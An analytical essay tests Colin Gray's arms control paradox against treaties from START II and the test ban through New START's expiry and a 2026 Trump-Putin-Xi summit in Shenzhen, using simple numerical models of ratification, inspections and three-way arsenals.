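Relations between Washington and Moscow improved greatly after the Soviet Union dissolved. The United States paid Russia to dismantle missiles and guard warheads, and neither government expected the other to attack. These years produced several arms control agreements, but good relations did not guarantee that agreements would be adopted or last. By the summer of 2002 the two countries had lost both START II, a treaty on long-range missiles, and the ABM Treaty. The United States had also turned down a ban on nuclear tests and a system of inspections for biological weapons.

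### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states arm because they have political quarrels. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official writing in 2021 for CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, quotes Gray's view that countries "do not fight because they are armed". Two states with a serious quarrel will therefore refuse to give up the weapons they might need to settle it, while two states without one can disarm easily because they had no use for the weapons against each other. The publisher's description of the book, reproduced on LibraryCat, calls this the Arms Control Paradox.

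Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the paradox to the present. He points out that the United States neither wants nor needs arms treaties with Britain or France but might need them with Russia and China. In his view, those two governments want to overturn the international order that Washington wants to preserve, so no treaty can serve both sides, and an adversary that signs one is looking for an advantage. He notes that the Soviet Union's greatest build-up of large, accurate missiles came after it signed the ABM Treaty.

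In a foreword to Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Keith Payne writes that hostility has to ease before arms control can progress. The treaties of 1963 and 1987 both came with a thaw, which fits his view.

The agreements of 1972 are harder for Gray's followers to explain. Trachtenberg allows for them by saying that treaties between adversaries are either impossible to conclude or unlikely to benefit the United States. This is a much weaker claim than saying such treaties are impossible. The signing of SALT does not contradict it, so a critic has to argue that SALT served American interests.

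Applied to the 1990s, the paradox implies that the powers should have reached agreements easily, that those agreements should have led governments to do little they would not have done anyway, and that agreements should have collapsed only when hostility returned. A defender of Gray might add that governments neglect treaties they don't need, so some would lapse in calm years too. This version fits the facts better, but it can explain any outcome in a calm period, because good relations would account both for treaties succeeding and for governments not caring when they fail.

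Only the version without this addition can be tested. The best evidence against that version would be an agreement that failed while relations were good, for reasons other than rivalry, even though at least one government still wanted it.

### Two agreements that succeeded

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans chemical weapons, requires members to destroy their stocks, and allows inspections of commercial chemical plants as well as military depots. A member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and finished destroying it in 2017. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes and finished in 2023.

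Gray's view is partly right. The American army was going to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons anyway, because Congress had ordered it to in 1985. But neither government would have opened its chemical industry to foreign inspectors without the treaty, and Russia needed foreign money to destroy its weapons. It is also hard to call the convention unimportant when it is one of the most intrusive agreements the great powers have ever accepted.

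In May 1995 the members of the NPT extended it indefinitely. The treaty had taken effect in 1970 and required them to decide after 25 years whether to renew it for a fixed period or permanently. Washington and Moscow both campaigned for a permanent treaty. The other members accepted without a vote after the nuclear powers promised to complete a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. As in 1968, the interest Washington and Moscow shared in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons did not depend on good relations.

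### START II and the Russian parliament

George H. W. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II in Moscow on 3 January 1993. It would have cut each side's deployed long-range warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 by 2003 and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The ban would have corrected the main omission of SALT I.

The US Senate took three years to approve START II, then did so by 87 votes to 4. The delay reflected a loss of urgency more than opposition, though START I also had to enter into force first, which happened in December 1994. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes how many former supporters of treaties turned to American-funded projects to secure and dismantle weapons, which they thought could reduce the danger faster than long negotiations followed by ratification battles.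 Cooperation with Russia therefore extended beyond treaties and sometimes replaced them.

Russia objected first to the treaty's terms. The treaty would ban the land-based missiles that carried most of Russia's warheads, but would still allow multiple warheads on submarine missiles, where the United States kept more of its own. To reach the new ceiling, Russia would have had to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles it could not afford. In 1997 the two governments moved the deadline back to the end of 2007 and outlined a START III with lower ceilings, which would have spared Russia much of the cost.

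The Communists were the largest party in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, and many deputies resented NATO's plans to admit former Soviet allies. The Duma was nevertheless preparing to vote on START II in December 1998 when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and the deputies postponed the vote. They were ready to try again in spring 1999, but in March NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and they postponed it a second time.

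The Duma finally approved START II on 14 April 2000, by 288 votes to 131. Vladimir Putin had just won the presidency after taking a hard line in the war in Chechnya, and elections in December had given him a friendlier parliament. The deputies stipulated that Russia would not complete ratification until the US Senate approved the 1997 changes, which included agreements on how the ABM Treaty applied to shorter-range defences. Republican senators opposed those agreements, and the Clinton administration never submitted them. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

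"Collapse without rising rivalry" only partly describes the failure of START II. Russian deputies delayed the vote by about 16 months in reaction to American use of force in Iraq and Kosovo. But the Duma had already held up the treaty for more than three years because of its terms and Russian party politics. Had the Duma voted in December 1998, the treaty would probably still have been caught up in the American dispute over missile defence. It finally collapsed during one of the warmest periods in the relationship, three weeks after the two presidents had signed another treaty on the same weapons.

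### The test ban in the Senate

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. It bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that Kennedy and Khrushchev had left out in 1963. It provides for on-site inspections and a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it.

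Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to hold hearings on the treaty. He wanted the Senate to deal first with the 1997 ABM agreements, which he hoped to defeat. In September 1999 all 45 Democrats demanded action. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered a vote within about two weeks, and the Democrats accepted before they had the votes they needed. Clinton then asked for a postponement, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one. But a small group of conservatives wanted to defeat the treaty and would not agree to a delay.

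The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October by 51 votes to 48. Approval required 67 votes. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) reports that every Democrat who voted was in favour, along with 7 per cent of Republicans (four senators). Even with all 45 Democrats, Clinton would have needed 22 Republicans.

Senators who opposed the treaty had substantive objections. They argued that the monitoring network would miss very small Russian or Chinese tests, and that the United States might one day need to test its own ageing warheads. The directors of the American weapons laboratories had told the Senate that their programme for maintaining warheads without explosions was promising but not yet proven. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had raised similar objections in 1963, but by 1999 they supported the treaty.

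Relations with the other nuclear powers had worsened that year. NATO's war over Kosovo had angered Moscow, American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and a congressional committee had accused China of stealing warhead designs. These tensions probably lost the treaty some votes. But they cannot explain why the Senate split so sharply by party, because Democrats had read the same reports about China, or why Helms had blocked the treaty since 1997, when relations were calmer.

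The test ban is therefore a fairly good case of an agreement failing without rising rivalry, although only ratification failed. The Senate removed the legal commitment, but Dodge, a critic of arms control, complains that the United States has kept to the treaty's terms ever since.

### Why hawks find ratification easier

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz try to explain why presidents with a reputation for toughness seem to have less trouble with the Senate. They argue that a less hawkish president could also have gone to China, despite the common saying that only Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have done it, but that such a president would have had to give up more.

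They begin with a formal model. Suppose a country spends a share m of its resources on its military and its rival spends n. A politician in the first country values the outcome at

U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + n)

The first term is what remains for other uses. The fraction m/(m + n) is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are contesting, such as influence or territory, and g measures how much the politician cares about that share. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

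Take invented numbers. Both countries spend 0.2, and a treaty would cut both to 0.1. If the rival cheats, it stays at 0.2.

| Politician | g | No treaty | Both sides comply | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0.45 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| Hawk | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.32 |

The dove, the moderate and the hawk all prefer the treaty if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, the moderate and the hawk would rather have had no treaty, but the dove is still better off because the dove wanted to spend less anyway. With these numbers, the dividing line is g = 0.6. Senators know less than the president about whether the rival will cheat. When a hawk signs, they can infer that the treaty is safe, since a hawk would not have signed otherwise. They can infer much less from a dove's signature.

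A dovish president needs support from someone senators trust, usually a more hawkish senator who specialises in defence. That senator can ask for something in return, such as money for weapons the treaty does not cover. This concession is the "ratification premium". In the model, the endorsement remains informative even if everyone knows about the concession, because the senator would demand a larger one for a dangerous treaty than for a safe one.

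Kreps and colleagues tested the idea on two pairs of treaties. Nixon won support for SALT I by backing weapons programmes he wanted anyway, whereas Carter almost secured SALT II by raising the defence budget more than he wanted. George W. Bush got the Moscow Treaty of 2002 through the Senate with hardly any concessions. Barack Obama won approval for the New START treaty in 2010, by 71 votes to 26, only after promising about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons programmes.

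They also list 15 agreements since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate eventually approved them all. Democrats signed six and failed with two, SALT II and the test ban. If the two failures were distributed at random among the 15, both would be Democratic agreements about one time in seven, so the difference could easily be chance. Kreps and colleagues likewise report no significant difference in the rate of ratification, and their claim is about how much presidents must concede to win it.

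Kreps and colleagues say that the treaties in each pair of case studies had similar international settings, but relations with Moscow differed. Nixon and Bush presented their treaties when relations were warm. Carter presented his shortly before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Obama two years after Russia's war with Georgia. Some of the apparent disadvantage of being a Democrat may have been due to worse relations with Moscow.

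Two Senate votes under Clinton allow a closer comparison. In April 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, with 29 of 55 Republicans in favour. In October 1999, with the same number of Republicans in the Senate, only four voted for the test ban. A Republican president had signed the convention, the chemical industry supported it, and Robert Dole, Clinton's opponent in the 1996 election, endorsed it at the last moment. Clinton had also conceded to Helms the merger of the independent arms control agency into the State Department. By 1999 the House of Representatives had impeached Clinton, and no prominent Republican was willing to vouch for the test ban.

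This mostly supports the theory. However, Kreps and colleagues expected presidents to bargain with defence programmes, since unrelated favours would look improper, and Clinton bargained partly by reorganising a government department. He also offered money and promises about maintaining warheads to win support for the test ban, but still lost. The loss is consistent with the theory if he offered too little, but nobody knows what offer, if any, would have been enough.

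### Inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, did not stop the secret Soviet programme, which Yeltsin admitted in 1992 had continued until that year. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Although relations were good, the visits gradually stopped within a few years, as Russia kept its military laboratories closed and its inspectors asked for access to Western drug companies.

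In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would require declarations from laboratories and factories, visits to check them, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. The Bush administration said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In December the administration proposed ending the negotiations, and the convention's review conference broke up without a result.

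The American objections closely match Coe and Vaynman's account of why inspections fail. A chemical arsenal large enough to matter in war weighs thousands of tonnes, so inspectors have something to find. But a laboratory can grow a dangerous bacterium from a tiny sample, in fermenters that can also make vaccines. Inspectors would therefore have had to look very closely to find anything, and drug companies feared this would reveal strains and processes that rivals could profit from knowing. Military secrecy mattered too. The protocol might have exposed secret defensive research by American agencies, including a test model of a germ bomb, that the *New York Times* reported in September 2001.

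Distrust of other states contributed to the decision, but it was largely distrust of countries such as Iraq and Iran. Rivalry with Russia had not risen, and European allies of the United States wanted the protocol, but it still failed. Some critics thought the Bush administration was simply hostile to treaties, and a different president might have asked for changes instead of rejecting the protocol. But Clinton's officials had also been divided about it and had never found a version they liked.

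### Leaving the ABM Treaty

By the late 1990s American supporters of missile defence were worried mainly about countries other than Russia. In July 1998 a commission appointed by Congress concluded that hostile states could build long-range missiles with little warning, and in August North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. On 13 December 2001 Bush gave Russia the six months' notice required to withdraw from the ABM Treaty.

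Clinton tried to persuade Moscow to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that the United States could build a limited missile defence. Russia refused because it saw a limited system as the start of a larger one. In September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor. Edelman traces the later US withdrawal from the treaty to the failure of Clinton's talks with Russia, but adds that Bush wanted a more extensive system than Clinton did.

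Bush had other reasons to leave the ABM Treaty. According to CISSM, his administration regarded formal arms control as unnecessary, and even dangerous if it got in the way of weapons the United States might need. The treaty had also lost some of its early supporters. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty advanced disarmament, stability and American advantage together. Officials who wanted an advantage supported it in 1972 because Congress would not pay for defences. By 1999 Congress was willing to pay, so Republicans who wanted an advantage no longer had a reason to keep the treaty.

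Good relations made it easier for the United States to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Putin had helped the United States after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and he did not threaten to retaliate for the withdrawal. Bush would have had more reason to hesitate if he had expected Moscow to respond with hundreds of new missiles.

Gray's followers can reply that nothing important was lost, because friendly countries don't need such a treaty. Payne and Dodge's publisher makes this argument, and Dodge stresses that the withdrawal was followed by cuts in offensive weapons, not the arms race many people had expected. But Russia wanted to keep the treaty and argued for it until the end. When one party abandons an agreement that the other values, coordination has failed, even if the disappointed party reacts calmly. This is the period's clearest case of an agreement collapsing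 without rising rivalry.

### The Moscow Treaty

The cuts Dodge mentions came in the Moscow Treaty, which Bush and Putin signed on 24 May 2002 after about five months of negotiation. Each country would reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Both leaders had already announced cuts of roughly that size, and Putin had wanted them in a binding text.

The treaty had no verification of its own. It relied on the inspections under START I, which were due to end in December 2009, three years before the new limit applied. The limit would take effect and expire on the same day, and neither side had to destroy any warheads. John Kerry, a Democratic senator, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". Kreps and colleagues recount that the administration answered by pointing to START I and to warming relations with Russia.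 Senators voted down amendments on verification by 50 to 45, then approved the treaty in March 2003 by 95 to 0.

This agreement fits the paradox better than any other of the period. It was easy to reach and required little that the two governments had not already decided to do. Edelman credits it with the largest numerical reductions of any nuclear treaty. That is true of the figures in the text, but they are little evidence of what the treaty caused. The treaty also added no new verification, as Vaynman's theory would predict between confident governments.

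The Duma was about to vote on the treaty when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and it postponed the vote until May. The delay was short because the treaty required Russia to give up almost nothing. Similar interruptions to START II, which required much more of Russia, had lasted more than a year.

### When relations worsened

Edelman dates the steep decline in relations from 2003. The war in Iraq contributed, and popular revolts against the governments of Georgia and Ukraine seem to have convinced Putin that Washington hoped to see the same in Russia. He attacked American policy in a Munich speech in February 2007. That December, Russia suspended its participation in the CFE treaty on conventional forces, which has no provision for suspension. NATO countries had refused to ratify an updated version until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Growing hostility explains much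 of this failure, as Gray would expect.

Worry about third countries persisted as the rivalry returned. In 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, complained to Washington that the INF Treaty kept Russia from having missiles that its neighbours were free to build. In 2007 he told the Americans that Russia wanted such missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The United States had made a similar case against the ABM Treaty, which it left in 2002 because of North Korea and others. Later in 2007 the two governments tried to persuade other countries to join the INF Treaty, but none would.

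The later decline in relations also weakens the claim that agreements between friendly states are unnecessary, because treaties are signed for years or decades and relations can change in that time. START I dated from the last months of the Cold War, and its inspectors were still visiting missile bases in August 2008, when Russia and Georgia went to war. Agreements made in calm years do not always hold when relations worsen. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia broke that promise in 2014. The memorandum had no means of enforcement, whereas under START I a country that shut out the other side's inspectors would have lost its own right to inspect.

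## New START and the end of binding limits, 2009–2026

START I expired on 5 December 2009, before Washington and Moscow had finished a replacement, and the American inspectors left Russia. Relations were improving, however. Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had spent the year repairing the damage done by the war in Georgia, an effort American officials called the "reset". They signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, with an option to add five more.

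Each country had seven years to meet the limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine published the numbers both declared at the start.

| | Limit from February 2018 | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed long-range warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Deployed long-range missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

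Russia was already below two of the three ceilings, so the United States had to make most of the cuts. But the ceilings also applied to whatever Russia built later, and Russia was replacing old single-warhead missiles with new ones that carry several. This weakens the case Gray's followers could make that the treaty was another easy agreement between powers on decent terms.

The inspections did something that satellites cannot. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how they worked at a missile base. The host declared how many warheads sat on each deployed missile there, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted. They could do this up to ten times a year. Suppose a country had put extra warheads on a fraction f of its missiles, and that the inspectors chose at random. The chance of finding at least one overloaded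 missile in a year would be

1 − (1 − f)^10

which is 89 per cent if a fifth of the missiles are overloaded, 65 per cent at one in ten, and 18 per cent at one in fifty. Inspectors would probably have caught a large breach within a year, but could easily have missed a small one.

In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. The United States and its allies imposed sanctions, but New START inspections continued, and Russia and the United States both met the treaty's limits by February 2018. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2020 that the American government still found both countries in full compliance.

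Keeping New START was easier than agreeing on a new treaty. Neither government needed another vote in its legislature, and a government that shut out the other's inspectors would have lost its own inspections in return. When Obama proposed in Berlin in June 2013 to cut deployed warheads by up to another third, Moscow showed little interest, even before it annexed Crimea. The survival of New START is therefore weaker evidence that rivals can coordinate under tension than a new treaty would have been.

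### The Iran deal

Washington, Moscow and Beijing reached one new agreement after Russia annexed Crimea, and it limited Iran's nuclear programme rather than their own weapons. They signed on to the deal with Britain, France, Germany and Iran on 14 July 2015. For periods of ten to fifteen years, Iran would run far fewer centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), keep only a small stock of enriched uranium, and enrich it to well below the level needed for a bomb. International inspectors would check compliance, and the other governments would lift sanctions in return.

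Russia helped carry out the Iran nuclear deal by taking about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium out of the country that December, and China agreed to help redesign a reactor that could have made plutonium. Both also accepted an unusual rule under which, if any party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States could veto that vote. In 1946 Moscow had refused to give up its veto over punishments for nuclear violations, but it now accepted that its veto could not stop sanctions on Iran from returning.

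Obama said afterwards that Russia's willingness to keep the Iran negotiations separate from Ukraine had surprised him. This cooperation fits Cameron's account of the NPT, in which rivals cooperated because they both wanted few nuclear powers. Like the NPT, the Iran deal restrained another country, so it shows little about whether the three rivals would restrain themselves.

President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected that the limits would expire, and that the deal covered neither Iran's missiles nor its support for armed groups in the region. Britain, France and Germany objected to the withdrawal as strongly as Russia and China did, so the change of president explains it better than great-power rivalry does. Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate, where it would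 have failed, so Trump could abandon it by signing an order. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. When the Europeans used the special rule to bring back UN sanctions in September 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

### The end of the INF Treaty

In July 2014 the American government accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, at ranges banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and later said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, 20 short of the treaty's lower limit. Russia countered that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The Obama administration tried and failed to bring Russia back into compliance. American officials said Russia had put the missile into service by 2017, and in December 2018 the NATO allies publicly endorsed the American accusation.

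Trump had already announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing both Russia and China. China had never belonged to the treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate it if China joined. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The next day Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, said he wanted to place missiles of the formerly banned range in Asia. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that would have violated it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

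Neither the Russian breach nor worry about China can explain the timing alone, because Washington had lived with the breach for more than four years and had kept to the treaty through two decades of Chinese missile accumulation. Washington would have had great difficulty persuading its allies to accept a withdrawal without the breach. It would also have had less to gain from leaving if not for China, because the treaty already allowed it to answer the Russian missile with weapons launched from aircraft and ships. The breach probably mattered more to the decision to leave, and China more to the lack of any serious effort to save the treaty. Russia's motives were similar, since the treaty did not bind some of its neighbours.

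The United States next left the Open Skies Treaty, a 1992 agreement that revived a proposal Eisenhower made in 1955. The treaty allowed its more than 30 members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Russian border with Georgia, and withdrew in November 2020 against the advice of European allies, who had fewer satellites and so benefited more from the flights. Russia left in December 2021. By then New START was the only treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons.

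### Extension and suspension

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that Trump offered a short extension of New START in late 2020 if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed to the full five years. The two governments completed the extension on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired.

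Relations had not improved when the United States and Russia extended New START. A Moscow court had sent the opposition leader Alexei Navalny to prison the day before, and American officials were still investigating a Russian intrusion into government computer networks. The extension was possible because it required little of either country. The treaty already provided for it, so Biden did not need the Senate, and neither country had to scrap a weapon. Even so, the two rivals chose to keep a binding limit that would otherwise have expired, at a time when relations were bad.

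The two governments also opened a "strategic stability dialogue", which met three times. Washington broke it off after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The two sides had agreed to pause inspections at the start of the Covid pandemic in 2020, and NTI's *The End of New START* reports that later in 2022 Russia refused American requests to restart them. On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He said Russia would not return unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then did the same.

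Russia said it would still observe the numerical limits, but the State Department could only partly check this. For 2024, the department judged with "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. It thought Russia had probably been close to 1,550 warheads for much of the year and might have slightly exceeded that number for part of it. The department refused to certify that Russia was complying, but did not call the breaches a threat to American security. According to NTI, this was one of three consecutive annual reports in which the department could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit but found no breakout from it.

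The doubt was about warheads, because satellites can count launchers. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian specialists, thought each side could probably monitor the two limits on launchers and bombers without the other's help, but would find the warhead limit harder. SALT had capped launchers for the same reason. The State Department admitted that inspections would not have removed all uncertainty, and the formula above supports this, since inspectors making ten visits a year could easily miss a few extra warheads.

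The United States also stayed below the ceilings. HSToday's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate* reported its published count of 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. The limits seem to have held, at least approximately, for three years without inspectors while the United States was arming a country at war with Russia. This can be read as restraint, but planning may also have contributed, since both countries had designed their new forces on the assumption that the limits would stay, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

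### Expiry

The treaty's text allowed only one extension. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for a year after expiry if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered it. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, describes talks in Abu Dhabi about an informal six-month arrangement. Axios reported the talks and Putin's spokesman confirmed them. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no such arrangement in place, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty to replace it.

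Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Asked on 17 February whether the two sides had an understanding, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said he knew of none, according to RFE/RL. If both have held back since, this is the tacit restraint that Schelling described. By August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way and that the Russian side saw no point in offering anything more.

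Each country could put many more warheads on weapons it already has. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the possible additions.

| | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | up to 400 | 400 to 500 in practice | up to 800 |
| Russia | about 400 | 200 to 300, perhaps more later | hundreds |

Loading the bombers would take days or weeks, the submarines many months, and the American land-based missiles longer still.

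Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that if Washington ignored the offer and began adding warheads, Russia might pull ahead in such a race. Schneider (2026) argues in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* that Trump was right to decline. Some Republicans in Congress had reached the same view, complaining in a January letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) that Russia had violated the treaty and that Moscow and Beijing were expanding their arsenals without restraint. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, objected that New START left out Russia's much larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons and did not cover China.

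The lack of verification was a weaker objection than it looked. Putin's offer would have continued the arrangement of the previous three years, during which American intelligence had seen no large breach, and refusing it did not bring the inspectors back. The omission of short-range weapons was a real gap, but every treaty since 1972 had left them out, and American presidents had signed anyway. The main change was China, because an American government that may want more warheads in response to China has a reason to refuse a limit that binds only the United States and Russia, even if Russia complies.

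Missile defence was an older Russian grievance. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) lists several new Russian weapons that Putin has said are meant to get past American defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone that New START did not cover. Russia accepted the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty calmly in 2001, so some of the damage from that withdrawal may have appeared many years later, when relations were worse.

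### China's refusal

China has never accepted a limit on its long-range nuclear weapons. The Pentagon estimates China's stockpile at a little over 600 warheads, nearly three times the 2020 figure, and expects about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Chinese officials say those two countries have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first.

China's position is self-interested, but the sizes of the three arsenals make it hard to fault. A freeze would hold China to a small fraction of what the United States and Russia have, much as a freeze in 1964 would have locked in Soviet inferiority. An equal ceiling near China's present number would require the other two to give up most of their weapons, while one near theirs would let China expand its arsenal to several times its present size, which Washington wants to prevent. Trump told Fox News in November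 2026 that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. He called that "a hard thing".

Inspections can also undermine a deal because, in Coe and Vaynman's account, a state that reveals too much gives its rival more reason to use the information against it than to keep the deal. China can safely reveal less than a state with a larger arsenal, because knowing where 600 warheads are would help an attacker far more than knowing where 5,000 are.

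American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first talks on nuclear arms control in several years, shortly before Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, held a summit in California. The Americans pressed for more openness about China's forces and for measures to reduce risk. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that the talks made little progress. In July 2024 China suspended them, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims. The Federation of American Scientists also lists American trade restrictions among the reasons.

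This was linkage in Kissinger's sense. Washington had used it against Moscow in 2022, and Moscow did the same in return in 2023. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said that year that the Americans could not choose only the arms control issues that interested them. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that governments can no longer keep nuclear talks apart from their other quarrels, though American presidents had already failed to do so in 1968 and 1980. Moscow now attaches conditions too, whereas in 1972 it received Nixon while his navy was mining Haiphong. Where governments practise linkage, tension directly reduces coordination, even on subjects where both sides would gain from an agreement.

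### Three arsenals

Moving from two powers to three also makes the arithmetic worse. Two rivals can both be satisfied with equality. Now let the three arsenals be A, B and C, and suppose that the first two governments each insist on matching the other two powers combined:

A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C

Adding the conditions A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, which is possible only if C is zero. If each of the three countries instead requires an arsenal at least k times the other two combined, adding the three conditions shows that the total must be at least 2k times itself. So k cannot exceed one half, and at one half the arsenals must be equal.

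Some invented numbers show how this affects a treaty between two of them. Washington and Moscow hold to 1,500 warheads each while Beijing builds.

| Chinese warheads | American warheads as a share of the other two arsenals combined | Chinese warheads as a share of the other two combined |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1,500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

China's buildup worsens the American position even though Russia has kept its word. If Washington responds by going above 1,500 warheads, Russia has a reason to follow. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress warned of this "two-nuclear-peer" threat and advised the government to decide what forces it needed before considering limits.

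The argument depends on what the weapons are for. A government that wants only to be sure of retaliating needs enough warheads that a sufficient number would survive an attack, and three governments can all have that at once, at many different force sizes. If 200 surviving warheads would deter anyone and an attack might destroy 80 per cent of a force, each government needs 1,000, whether it has one rival or two. Two rivals attacking together might destroy more, which would raise the figure without making the problem insoluble. A government that plans to strike its enemies' weapons, however, needs more warheads for every silo that either enemy digs. American planners have long planned for such strikes, which is why China's build-up troubles them more than a simple theory of deterrence would suggest.

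Third powers have sometimes made arms control easier. In 1963 and 1968, the prospect of a Chinese or West German bomb pushed Washington and Moscow together because they hoped a treaty might contain it. China's arsenal is now too large for a treaty between the other two to contain, so an agreement must include Beijing or leave both of them exposed to Chinese weapons. Russia also wants British and French weapons counted, but Britain and France object, as China does, that their arsenals are small.

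Smaller steps are easier. An article from the European Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States and Russia still carry out many of their Cold War risk-reduction measures, including advance notice of missile launches. Russia has a similar arrangement with China, and China warned the United States before long-range test launches into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, though no agreement required it. The article suggests that all three might voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it fills every launcher it has. But a ceiling that China does not expect to reach would not slow its build-up.

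### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first three-way meeting between leaders of their countries. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, and Trump called Putin "my friend". Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains four short points on the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

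Trump, Xi and Putin set no date for the dialogue and no limit on any weapon. Putin told reporters that the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds for expecting formal arms control talks, either with Washington alone or with Beijing included, as Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026) reported. A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said officials had not yet planned any three-way consultations on nuclear risk, though diplomats might arrange some themselves, according to Bashinform's *Ushakov* (2026).

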